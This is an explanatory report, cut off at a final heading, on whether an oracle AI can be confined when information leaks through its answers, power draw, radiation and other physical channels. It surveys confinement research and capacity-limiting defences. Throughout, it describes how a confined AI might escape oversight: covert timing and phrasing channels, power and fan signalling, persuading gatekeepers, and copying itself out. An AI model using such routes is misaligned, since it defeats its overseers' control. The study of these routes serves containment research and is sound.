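# Whether an oracle AI can be contained when its answers, radiation and power use leak information

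## What an oracle's containment is, and how information leaves a computer

An oracle is an artificial intelligence that may affect the world only by answering questions. Researchers in AI safety proposed it as a way to use a system more capable than its makers without giving it money, machinery or a network connection. Containment means the physical and software measures that should keep everything inside except the answers the operators permit. But a computer draws current and emits radiation in patterns that depend on what it is computing, and a person or machine outside the containment that picks up those patterns can learn things the operators never released. Even a permitted answer can carry more than its plain meaning, for instance in its timing or choice of wording. Some writers hold that nobody can stop such leakage, while others think operators can keep it below a harmful level.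 Another proposal is to encrypt the whole computation so that whatever leaks is useless to the receiver.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) assumed a simple architecture for the oracle. It runs on a bounded physical substrate, such as one machine or one room of machines, so it has a definite inside and outside. The operators can reset it, so they can ask the same system a question twice and discard whatever it learned in between. Its background knowledge is held in a read-only store. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

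In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) set out engineering requirements for a container in which to test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose abilities and aims are not yet known. The container must block unintended inputs as well as unintended outputs. It must return the hardware to a pristine state after each test, so the AI must never gain the access needed to rewrite firmware. Experiments that share hardware must not be able to signal to one another. A rerun on the same inputs must give the same result, with all randomness coming from an explicit seed. In 2016 they knew of no available software that met all these requirements.

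### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security researchers had encountered this problem decades earlier. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who wants to process confidential data with a program that belongs to someone else. The customer has to give the data to this program, which Lampson calls the service, and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to its owner. A service that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence, but Lampson observes that a leak generally leaves no sign.

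In his simplest examples, the service might keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message through the operating system. Subtler methods could use file locks. If a system prevents one program from reading a file while another writes to it, the service can signal yes or no by locking or unlocking a file, and a second program can test whether the file is locked. The service could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that a program running alongside can detect the changes in speed.

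In Lampson's best-remembered example, a service leaks data through its bill. The service's owner must get a copy to be paid, and the service can hide data in the exact amount. Lampson estimates that restricting the bill's form reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes stronger measures. He adds that if the owner pays for the resources the service consumes, the amount consumed also carries information to the owner. A landlord or utility that reads the electricity meter of an oracle's building can receive information from the oracle's power use in the same way.

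Lampson sorts the examples into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read from, then or later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information out. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as system load.

To block these channels, a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. Total isolation, in which it calls no other program, would then be enough, but Lampson dismisses this as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He therefore lets a confined program call other programs if they are either confined or trusted, and he treats the operating system's supervisor as trusted. Careful design of the supervisor can block leaks through storage. For the legitimate and covert channels, he gives two rules.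 Masking requires that the caller determine everything the confined program puts into them. Enforcement requires the supervisor to make the program conform to what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious disk activity.

When masking is applied to a bill, the customer sets the price. Lampson argues that this is less absurd than it sounds, because industrial purchase orders already work this way. The customer computes the price from the vendor's published terms, and the vendor may refuse the job.

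Two of his caveats have shaped the argument since. He doubts that anyone can rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he asks the reader to accept his own list as complete for the sake of the argument. People who think leakage can't be stopped build on this doubt. He also concedes that enforcement may take a lot of resources, and suggests limiting the capacity of the covert channels as a less demanding option for a customer who can tolerate some leakage. This is the starting point for people who want to hold leakage below a harmful level.

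In Lampson's terms, the oracle is the service, its operators are the customer, and the outside party is the service's owner. Storage channels look manageable, at least on paper, because the reset and the read-only store in the architecture of *Thinking inside the box* serve the same purpose as Lampson's rule against memory. Masking, however, fails for the answers, the one channel that the oracle must have. It works for a price because the customer can compute the price from a tariff, but operators who could compute the oracle's answer beforehand would have no use for the oracle.

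*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) analyzes a closely related case, in which a customer can check only that the bill looks roughly plausible. She can no longer guarantee confinement, but she can still put an upper limit on the leak, equal to the estimated capacity of the hidden path multiplied by the number of messages that pass through it. Operators who cannot derive an oracle's answers themselves are in no better position. They have more control over radiation and power use, because they could in principle specify a constant level of each and force the hardware to keep to it, though this could slow the computer and use more electricity.

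### Accident and intent

Lampson uses "covert" to describe the medium. Later security writers, whom this report follows from here on, call a channel covert when the sender leaks information deliberately. Anderson, in *Side Channels*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, defines a side channel as an accidental leak through a medium that nobody designed for communication.

The same computer can leak a signal by accident or send one that a program has chosen. Anderson recalls learning to program in 1972 on an IBM 1401. A radio tuned to its clock frequency of 1.5 MHz gave out a loud whistle that varied with the data the machine was processing. This whistle was a side channel, and some users debugged their programs by listening to it. A schoolmate then made the unchanged hardware send a chosen signal, by writing subroutines of different lengths that played a tune when called in the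 right order.

An outside party using a side channel gets only what the hardware happens to give off, whereas the sender in a covert channel can repeat itself, pick moments when the surroundings are quiet and use a code that corrects errors. Lampson noted that, with suitable coding, a program can send data reliably through any nonzero effect it has on the system, though the rate may be very low. We can therefore learn little from measurements of accidental leakage about the most that a capable oracle could send if it tried. Anderson reports that military emission testing allows for deliberate leakage. Besides listening passively, testers feed the device signals that simulate an attacker who has taken over its software and is trying to set up a covert channel.

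### The three routes

The permitted answers are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, and they can also carry other signals. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, lists the ways an agent can still encode information after the system has blocked every raw data connection. The agent can vary the interval between its calls, the length of an otherwise proper output, whether it makes a call at all, and which of several acceptable summaries or phrasings it chooses. The design pads outputs to fixed sizes and releases requests in fixed time windows. Its stated aim is to reduce these channels to a low rate that people can monitor, since eliminating them completely is impossible.

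Radiation and power use have the same physical origin. A digital chip consumes power mainly when its transistors switch. *ClawGuard* (2026) gives the usual approximation for dynamic power, which is the switching activity times the effective switched capacitance times the square of the supply voltage times the clock frequency. Different instructions and patterns of memory use change the switching activity, so the current rises and falls with the work. Anyone who can measure the supply current sees some of this directly. The changing currents also produce changing electromagnetic fields, and a circuit-board trace or a cable can act as an unintended antenna, as *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes. A distant receiver picks up a blurred and noisy version of the machine's total activity.

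Military usage calls leaked signals "Hijack" when they travel along a conductor such as a power line and "Tempest" when they travel as radio waves. Anderson notes that mains wiring can also pick up a computer's radio emissions and conduct them into neighbouring buildings, so even a thoroughly shielded room leaks if its power cable is unfiltered. Research on current AI hardware covers both kinds of signal. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses power recordings of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, taken while it ran AI models and while it ran unrelated programs.

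Information could also leave by other routes. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code. Containment would have to deal with sound, light and heat as well as radio and current, so Lampson's worry about whether a list of channels is complete applies here too.

### Four meanings of "defeated"

People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether leakage defeats containment, because they have different failures in mind.

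In computer security, the usual failure is that a secret inside the computer becomes known, such as a cryptographic key, a user's question or an answer that the operators withheld. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about recovering users' prompts and a model's output from language models that run on small local devices. The model doesn't have to take part in such a leak. Even a very slow leak can be enough to expose a secret. Anderson writes that designers of multilevel-secure systems, which hold data at several levels of classification, considered it a good result to limit a covert channel to one bit per second. At that rate it would be hard to smuggle out many satellite images, but a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes.

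Safety researchers often worry more that the oracle will influence someone outside. That person may well be an operator reading a permitted answer, and the answer need not contain anything secret. Babcock and colleagues cite role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded the people playing his gatekeepers to release him, although they stood to lose money by doing so. Others repeated the result. The experiments show that a human can persuade some people in conversation, which is weaker evidence about an oracle limited to short answers. But the same paper warns that narrow channels have their own dangers. An image can conceal a message or an exploit against the software that displays it, and a shielded room does not protect against such hidden content or against persuasion.

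A copy of the model itself could also leak. Babcock and colleagues write that many AGI designs would probably have copying themselves to other computers as a subgoal, and an outside party might also try to reconstruct a model from its emissions without the model's help. Because models are so large, a channel that is too insecure for cryptographic keys can still be too slow to leak the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each is 800 billion bits, which would take about 25,000 years to send at one bit per second (own calculation).

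Finally, information may leak inward, so that the oracle learns about the outside. Monitoring only the outputs will miss this. Babcock and colleagues mention an AI that reads deleted files left in a disk's free space, or keeps information from one test to the next. The oracle also learns from the operators' questions and from the choice of what went into the read-only store. Inward leaks can make outward ones more dangerous. In Lampson's file-lock example the receiver acknowledges each bit, and acknowledgements let a sender resend whatever did not arrive.

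### Measuring a leak

Information theory measures the information that leaves a computer. Its unit, the bit, is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two outcomes are equally likely. A choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits, because 2³ = 8.

Where the options are not equally likely, the average information is smaller. Entropy measures it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

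The sum runs over every value x that X can take, and p(x) is the probability of that value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its answer is easier to predict.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that an observation reveals about a secret. If X is the secret and Y the observation, then

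I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation if one already knew the secret, which is to say the noise. Suppose that the secret is one fair bit and that a receiver reads it correctly 90 per cent of the time. The observation has an entropy of 1 bit, the noise accounts for 0.47 of it, and so each reading reveals about 0.53 bits. A receiver that is right half the time learns nothing. Repeated readings of the same secret add up, though never to more than the secret's own entropy. That is why attackers on smartcards average measurements from several hundred transactions.

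Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of inputs can achieve. It is also the highest rate at which data can pass reliably, given good enough coding. Mutual information describes an accidental leak, in which nobody chose the secret to suit the channel. A deliberate sender can choose its inputs, so the safe figure to use is the capacity.

Without noise, a channel's capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs the program can produce, according to *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which uses these definitions to limit what a software agent can leak. If Lampson's bill can take only 1,024 different amounts, it can carry at most 10 bits, however the service chooses the amount.

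Radiation and current are noisy, continuous signals, and for these the basic result is the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power at the receiver. The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian and spread evenly over the band. For a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a signal with one-hundredth the power of the noise (−20 decibels), C = 1,000 × log₂(1 + 0.01), or about 14 bits per second (own calculation). A signal this weak could still deliver a 256-bit key in about 18 seconds, given ideal coding and a receiver that knows the code. Real links carry less than this maximum, sometimes much less.

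For weak signals, the formula is approximately C = 1.44 × B × S/N, so cutting the signal's power tenfold cuts the capacity tenfold. For strong signals, cutting S/N from 1,000 to 100 reduces the capacity by only about a third, so the first layers of shielding around a machine that emits strong signals may reduce capacity less than their decibel ratings suggest. No finite amount of attenuation brings C to exactly zero, which is consistent with Lampson's remark about small effects.

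A channel's capacity is a rate, and an oracle may run for years. A channel that leaks one bit per second leaks about 31.5 million bits in a year. Operators who tolerate some leakage therefore also need a leakage budget, which is the total number of bits that may escape over the oracle's working life before they judge the containment to have failed.

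## The case that leakage cannot be stopped

A leakage budget is useful only to operators who can keep to it. Several writers doubt that anyone could do so with a system much more capable than its builders. Their reasons come from different fields, but they fit together into one argument:

1. Every physical computation disturbs its surroundings.
2. Nobody can list every path by which the disturbance carries information.
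3. A capable confined system will find paths that its builders missed.

If all these premises are true, information will get out of any container around such a system. The third premise distinguishes an oracle from an ordinary computer, because a capable system could search for an unnoticed gap in its shielding and transmit through it.

### Containment as a way to buy time

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered running advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, so that people could watch it before deciding whether to give it access to their own world. He concluded that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes to support its view that powerful AI is uncontainable. Chalmers argued that an AI is useful only if it affects people somehow, and that people receive information from it even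 by watching it. He was not thinking of leaks through radiation. He added that operators would also have to keep information about themselves from leaking in, because a superintelligence could use that information to work out how to persuade them to release it. He still recommended virtual worlds for early, weaker systems.

For an oracle, Chalmers's remark is about the permitted answers. Operators can accept it in full and still try to stop everything else.

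In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defines the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the people in charge have authorized the exchange. In an essay for IAI, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes that his protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent answer.

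Under the protocol, Yampolskiy grades communication with the AI by security level, and operators limit both inputs and outputs more tightly at each higher level. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), operators should begin at the high levels and move down gradually to find the best one. Yampolskiy also wants them to ask only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI's help, and to have a group of experts review each question beforehand. His example is a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, equally likely to work, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The AI picks which one to try first, an answer that fits in a single bit. The right pick saves the scientist three years, and the wrong one leaves the scientist no worse off than an unlucky guess would.

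Safe questions come close to Lampson's masking, since the operators could produce the answer themselves and the oracle only saves them time. But it is unclear how many interesting questions have this form, and operators who profit from the answers will be tempted to ask slightly less safe ones. The protocol also covers only the answers, so an oracle limited to one bit per question still draws current and gives off heat while it computes that bit.

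Babcock and colleagues set out their requirements for a container in 2016. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) described what the container must protect against. They assume an AGI that might falsify its tests, plant dormant copies of itself in firmware, and hack other computers. Disconnecting the machine from the internet would not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from tampering. The AGI could also communicate with distant people by varying its power use, and they write that "presumably other modes also exist that we're not yet aware of".

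There is some evidence that builders miss flaws. A search of a public database of software flaws found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. This is good evidence about software with millions of lines of code, but it is weaker evidence about physical barriers such as a metal wall.

Babcock and colleagues distinguish three grades of containment by how much they burden developers. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as using specialized hardware or preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment requires a strong theoretical reason to believe that nothing could get around it. Examples are a few yes-or-no questions with securely shuffled answers, a data centre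 in a very inaccessible place, or a computation that stays encrypted throughout. Babcock and colleagues expect that developers in a race would refuse heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. Leakage might therefore continue for economic reasons even if engineers knew how to stop it.

They agree with the pessimists that containment is not a long-term solution, and want to use it for testing AGIs whose safety will eventually depend on something else. Similarly, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that the most capable systems on its scale of escape potential cannot be confined indefinitely, but that people could still benefit from a contained AGI in a limited capacity. These judgements concern how long a container would last, and none includes a leakage rate.

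### The proof that containment is uncomputable

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use a theorem to argue that containment is impossible in principle because of a limit on what any computer can compute.

That limit comes from the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s. Some programs finish and others run forever. No checker can predict in finite time, for every program and input, which will happen. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

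The proof shows that anyone with a perfect test for harm could build this impossible checker:

1. Let R be the AI's program and D its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world. Suppose that a function Harm(R, D) always finishes, and correctly returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. A controller could run Harm first and block R whenever the result is TRUE.
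2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes finite time.
3. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine, the abstract computer of the theory, is isolated from the world. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if T finishes, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The result is TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
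5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can, Harm does not exist.

Suppose T searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. HaltHarm then hurts somebody only if such a number exists. To classify this program correctly, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a problem in number theory that dates from 1742.

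Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, R, can simulate any Turing machine and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem depends on how it defines containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The controller must therefore sort every program correctly. A controller that may also block harmless programs does not need Harm. It could block everything, which would be safe but useless. Operators could also apply many cautious rules that fall between blocking everything and sorting perfectly.

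The theorem also concerns all programs at once, and particular cases can be solvable even when no general method exists. *On Controllability of AI*, which is otherwise pessimistic, grants that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", small programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. In 2016 nobody knew whether any program with five internal states could beat the record holder, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that none could, although the general problem is undecidable.

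They reply that provable guarantees exist only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. That is plausible for a system that acts freely in the world, but less so for an oracle on a bounded machine with a time limit. Turing machines have unlimited memory and time, whereas operators who switch off the oracle after an hour need only know what it can do within that hour. They could still be unable to predict the effect of its answers.

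None of the five steps involves energy, distance or noise. The third step assumes perfect isolation, which contradicts the first premise of the leakage argument. A wall weakens a given radio signal by the same factor whichever program produced it. Channel capacity is a maximum over all possible inputs, so a limit on it holds for any program, and nobody has to inspect the program. The theorem is relevant to what people will do in response to the bits that get out, since no general procedure can tell in every case whether an answer will cause harm.

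Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which they state as saying that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. Fox (2024) disputes this use of the theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He finds that it does not in general settle whether a given trait of a machine is decidable, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine is contained is not necessarily impossible. Leakage is a reason for caution in applying the theorem, which concerns the function that a program computes. Two programs that compute the same function can draw quite different amounts of power, and how much they leak also depends on the chip and the room.

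### Some leakage and enough leakage

The first premise is sound. A computer turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, which has to leave the room or the machine will overheat, so no container can completely close off a working computer. Even a perfect radio shield would not block gravity, and a machine that moves energy from one place to another slightly changes its gravitational pull on everything around it.

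But such effects can be extremely small. A thousand joules of energy has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, so if it moved, its pull on a distant object would be about a billion times weaker than that of a 10-milligram fly in the same place (own calculation). A pump or a disk drive moves far more mass, but the example still shows that little follows from merely saying that something always escapes.

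How much a leak matters depends on its rate. If a channel has a bandwidth of one megahertz and the signal has a millionth of the power of the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives about 1.4 bits per second, or some 450 million bits in ten years. If the signal is a further billion times weaker, the ten-year total is less than half a bit (own calculation), too little for an outsider to learn the answer to one yes-or-no question with certainty. The first premise is equally true in both cases. People who think that even one bit may be enough for disaster will want a very small total, but they too need to estimate it before they can say that a particular container fails.

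### Paths that nobody listed

Schroeder de Witt points out that guaranteeing confinement requires finding and removing every channel, which Lampson doubted anyone could do. Lampson's doubt is hard to dispute when applied to ways of encoding a message, because a program can combine timing, fan speed and processor load in any number of ways.

Engineers do not have to list the encodings, though, if they can block what carries them. Sound needs matter to travel through, so a vacuum stops it whether it comes from a fan or a loudspeaker. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) applies this principle in a design for a proposed agent, BoMAI. The human operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete box with a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves. The computer is set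 into the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot take the machine apart. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. The paper argues that, under its stated assumptions, the box can prevent the operator from passing more than a chosen number of bits to the outside during one session.

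This moves the problem from an endless list of encodings to a short list of carriers, such as matter, sound, heat and electromagnetic fields. Blocking those carriers can still fail in practice, because seams and door seals may perform worse than specified, and power has to come in and heat has to go out. The second premise is therefore strong against a container that blocks known tricks one at a time, but much weaker against thick barriers with a few well-understood openings. Against those barriers, it depends on the possibility that the list of carriers is incomplete.

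### What a capable system could find

Intelligence can help an oracle use a channel, but it cannot raise the channel's capacity, which is the highest reliable rate that any coding can achieve. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue more generally, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, that a superintelligence would still be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For a leak to have any effect, someone or something outside must also receive the signal and respond to it.

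The third premise is stronger when applied to the measurements that go into the formula. The guidelines mention speculation that an AI could turn ordinary components into radio transmitters. An oracle that did so might produce a stronger signal than any program its engineers had tried, in which case the value of S they used to calculate the capacity would be too small. To be safe against every program, they could assume that all the electrical power goes into the signal. For a machine that draws 1,000 watts, and a receiver that collects everything that gets through the wall and is limited only by room-temperature thermal noise, the wall would have to weaken the signal by about 235 decibels to keep the leak to one bit per second (own calculation). This case is deliberately extreme, since nobody knows how to make a processor radiate all its power as a useful signal, but it shows how much shielding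 engineers would need if they assumed nothing about what the oracle can invent.

The oracle would also have to learn enough about its surroundings to exploit them. Babcock and colleagues point out in the guidelines that researchers control everything a contained AGI learns from, which makes it easier to keep secrets from it than from most attackers. How much this helps is disputed. They report that Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligence could work out much of how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, has argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. If George is right, an oracle with a read-only store and frequent resets would have trouble discovering a path that nobody had described to it. On Yudkowsky's view, those precautions would delay it less.

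### The appeal to unknown physics

Some of the pessimists go further and suggest that a superintelligence might use undiscovered physical effects. Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2016) has a heading for "Beyond Current Physics Attacks" among the possible escape paths. The 2017 guidelines mention that an AI might choose computations that trigger "unknown corner cases in physics", but treat this as less pressing than ordinary software flaws.

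An oracle could plausibly leak information without breaking any law of physics, by using one that its builders had never heard of. A builder in 1850 who wanted a sealed room would have thought of sound, light and smuggled letters, but not radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz did not demonstrate until the late 1880s. A metal box might have blocked them, but only by luck. Fox is confident that no machine can transcend the laws of physics, but also says that those laws are not yet known and may never be fully known.

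To support the suggestion, someone would need to find a repeatable effect that known physics does not explain, at the voltages, frequencies and temperatures inside a computer. Software would have to be able to vary the effect, and something beyond the wall would have to respond to it. The oracle would also have to discover all this by experimenting only on its own circuits. None of these writers offers such an effect, and one is unlikely to be found in a computer, because engineers have measured ordinary electronics so thoroughly.

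No measurement could rule out a leak, because an instrument detects only influences that act on it and exceed some minimum strength. Operators could check for missing energy of any kind by comparing the electricity going into a 1,000-watt machine with the heat coming out. But if the two agreed to within one part in a thousand, up to a watt could still be unaccounted for. A watt could carry more than 10²⁰ bits per second to an ideal receiver at room temperature (own calculation).

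For the same reason, nobody can include unknown physics in a leakage budget. Its bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio are unknown, and the objection applies equally however thick the walls are. Operators can treat it only as a small, unmeasured probability that their whole calculation is wrong. Running the oracle for less time would give it fewer chances to find such an effect, but operators still wouldn't know how small the probability is.

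## The case that leakage can be held below a harmful level

A leakage budget can cover only the paths that known physics allows. Operators would estimate the capacity of each path, then weaken the signals or add noise until the total fitted the budget. The container would still leak, but an outside party who listened for years would collect too little information to use.

This approach builds on Lampson's less demanding option of limiting channel capacity. Although he had doubts about listing every channel, he called the number of channels through a supervisor "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and he thought programmers could write a supervisor that guarded them all.

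### Thresholds for classified computers

In 1985 the US Department of Defense gave figures for tolerable leakage in its criteria for evaluating secure computer systems. The figures applied to multilevel-secure machines, where a program with access to secret files might signal to a program without access. To earn one of the higher ratings, a developer had to search for channels for such signals and measure or estimate the maximum rate at which each could leak information.

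| Top speed of the channel | Treatment under the 1985 criteria |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too fast for a system that claims to be secure |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Slow it to 1 bit per second if performance allows, and be able to audit its use |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, but be able to audit its use |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | No action |

The department chose 100 bits per second because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it thought a system that could leak information as fast as a common device printed it should not be called "secure". It tolerated slow channels because they were deeply embedded in existing designs, and slowing them further could have reduced the computer's performance for all users.

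The limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second did not follow from any specific policy, according to the official 1993 guide to covert channels, one of the US government manuals known as *The Rainbow Books*. The guide recommends that each site set its own limits after working out what an attacker could do with the leak. In one of its two examples, a site processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about two million bits, on a system with a channel of 10,000 bits per second. The site could tolerate that channel, because an attacker could extract only 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and would probably show up in the audit records before extracting many more. In the other example, a site generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide proposes a limit of 0.002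 bits per second. The acceptable rates for the two sites differ by a factor of five million (own calculation).

Programmers could slow a channel down in several ways, some of which reduced performance much more than others. Many operating systems, for example, numbered new processes in sequence, so a receiver could start two and tell from their numbers whether the sender had started another in between. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random reduced that to almost nothing, with almost no loss of performance. "Fuzzy time", which blurs the clock that programs can read, reduced a VAX computer's performance by 5 to 6 per cent. Adding decoy processes that altered shared variables at random could remove up to about 75 per cent of a typical channel's capacity, but it also slowed the whole machine.

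Auditing is a weaker defence because a program can encrypt its message. An auditor may discover that the program has used a channel, but can't read the encrypted message or distinguish it from noise.

The thresholds also apply to each channel separately. A program with twenty channels, each just under one bit per second, could leak nearly twenty bits per second and still meet every limit. The guide recommends that developers consider such combinations, although the criteria did not require it. A limit on an oracle's leakage has to cover all its channels together, because an outside party could monitor several at once.

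A limit on a channel's capacity, which is a long-run average rate, can miss a short message. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a noiseless channel that takes one clock tick to send its first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. It slows down so quickly that its capacity is zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. With one-millisecond ticks, it would carry 34 bits in its first year and one more in its second (own calculation). Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion", under which designers also consider how long a covert message could be and how accurately it would arrive. A leakage budget that counts total bits would catch the leak from such a channel.

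Moskowitz and Kang, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, also explain why practical systems keep some covert channels. When a low-security program sends an update to a high-security database, it needs an acknowledgement to confirm that the update arrived. The high-security side can signal by varying when it sends the acknowledgement. Designers can block the acknowledgement, but then the system may lose data without anyone noticing. An oracle's operators have a similar problem because they need to know when it has finished, and that timing can carry information.

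### A data centre whose owner might cheat

These channels run between programs that share a computer. An oracle could have a machine to itself, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called physical isolation "reasonably easy". *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates what isolation would take with current AI hardware, although for a different purpose. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the proposal in May 2026.

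Under the proposal, an international agreement would restrict what AI chips may do. A country or company that owns a data centre would promise, for instance, to run only approved models and carry out no undeclared training. Inspectors would check this by tapping the cables that connect the chips with one another and with users. The taps are useful only if they capture nearly all the traffic, so the owner might try to evade them by sending data by radio, sound or some other path.

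MIRI assumes that the owner is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who exploits any gap as long as the risk of detection stays low. The owner loses if inspectors catch it cheating once, whereas in ordinary computer security the defender loses after a single successful break-in. The inspectors can therefore keep adding imperfect detection methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

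This owner also needs a lot of bandwidth, because machines training one model together must exchange huge amounts of data. A few thousand bits per second is useless for the usual training method and nearly useless for secretly running a model across several machines. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a mid-sized model's weights would take years. MIRI therefore tolerates a leak of a few thousand bits per second, which makes the defences much cheaper than if they had to stop every leak.

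Like Lampson, MIRI holds that the number of independent channels is finite, and adds that defenders can cover them all. Its survey lists electromagnetic waves, sound in air, solids and cooling water, electrical signals in power lines and the water, and people carrying devices in or out. Some of these channels can carry data very quickly if the owner has hidden a transmitter. In published experiments, ultrasound has carried 800,000 bits per second across 0.7 metres of air and about 17 million bits per second through 63.5 millimetres of steel.

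The defences combine inspection, attenuation, noise and sensors. The proposal relates them through the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C ≤ B log₂(1 + aP/J)

P is the most power the owner can put into a covert signal without being noticed, a is the fraction of that power that gets past the barriers, and J is the power of the noise the inspectors add. Inspections and sensors reduce P by forcing the owner to use weaker or better-hidden transmitters. Enclosures and filters reduce a, and jammers raise J. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, these measures together must keep the signal's power below a millionth of the noise's.

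The inspectors can still listen while they jam, because they generate the noise, which the owner can't predict, and can subtract it from what their sensors pick up. Experiments with ordinary radios have reduced known noise this way by a factor of about 8,000. The inspectors can also switch the jammer off for an instant and listen before the owner has time to react.

In MIRI's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds eight racks of Nvidia chips, and air, water and cables pass through ducts with at least two right-angled bends. Metal sheets separate the racks, and the power cables have filters. The cooling water falls through air into a transparent tank. This gap keeps the water from conducting ultrasound or a voltage out of the enclosure, and prevents anyone from hiding a cable inside the pipe. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone tunnels under the building and drills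 upward.

For hidden devices, inspectors would examine a random sample of the hardware. If a fraction p of the racks contains a device and every inspection of a tampered rack finds it, then a sample of n racks exposes the cheating with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one rack in ten contains devices, inspecting a sample of ten racks has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one rack in a hundred does, the chance is just under 10 per cent (own calculation). Taking a rack apart may also destroy it. MIRI puts the price of a rack at about $4 million, so each sample of ten could cost tens of millions of dollars. The author is not sure that even destructive inspection would give the defenders the advantage.

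The parts for one eight-rack enclosure would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. This supports the proposal's claim that the parts would cost less than 1 per cent of the cluster's price. The estimate excludes the cost of guards and destroyed hardware, and assumes mass production for data centres worldwide. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers now build the power filters mostly by hand and to order.

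All this comes from three weeks of research by one author, who asks readers to look for leakage channels the research missed. The author says the parties to an agreement would probably want to build and attack a prototype before relying on the design. The physics behind the individual barriers is well established, but it is less certain that the barriers would work together around racks that need large flows of air, water and electricity.

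### What carries over to an oracle

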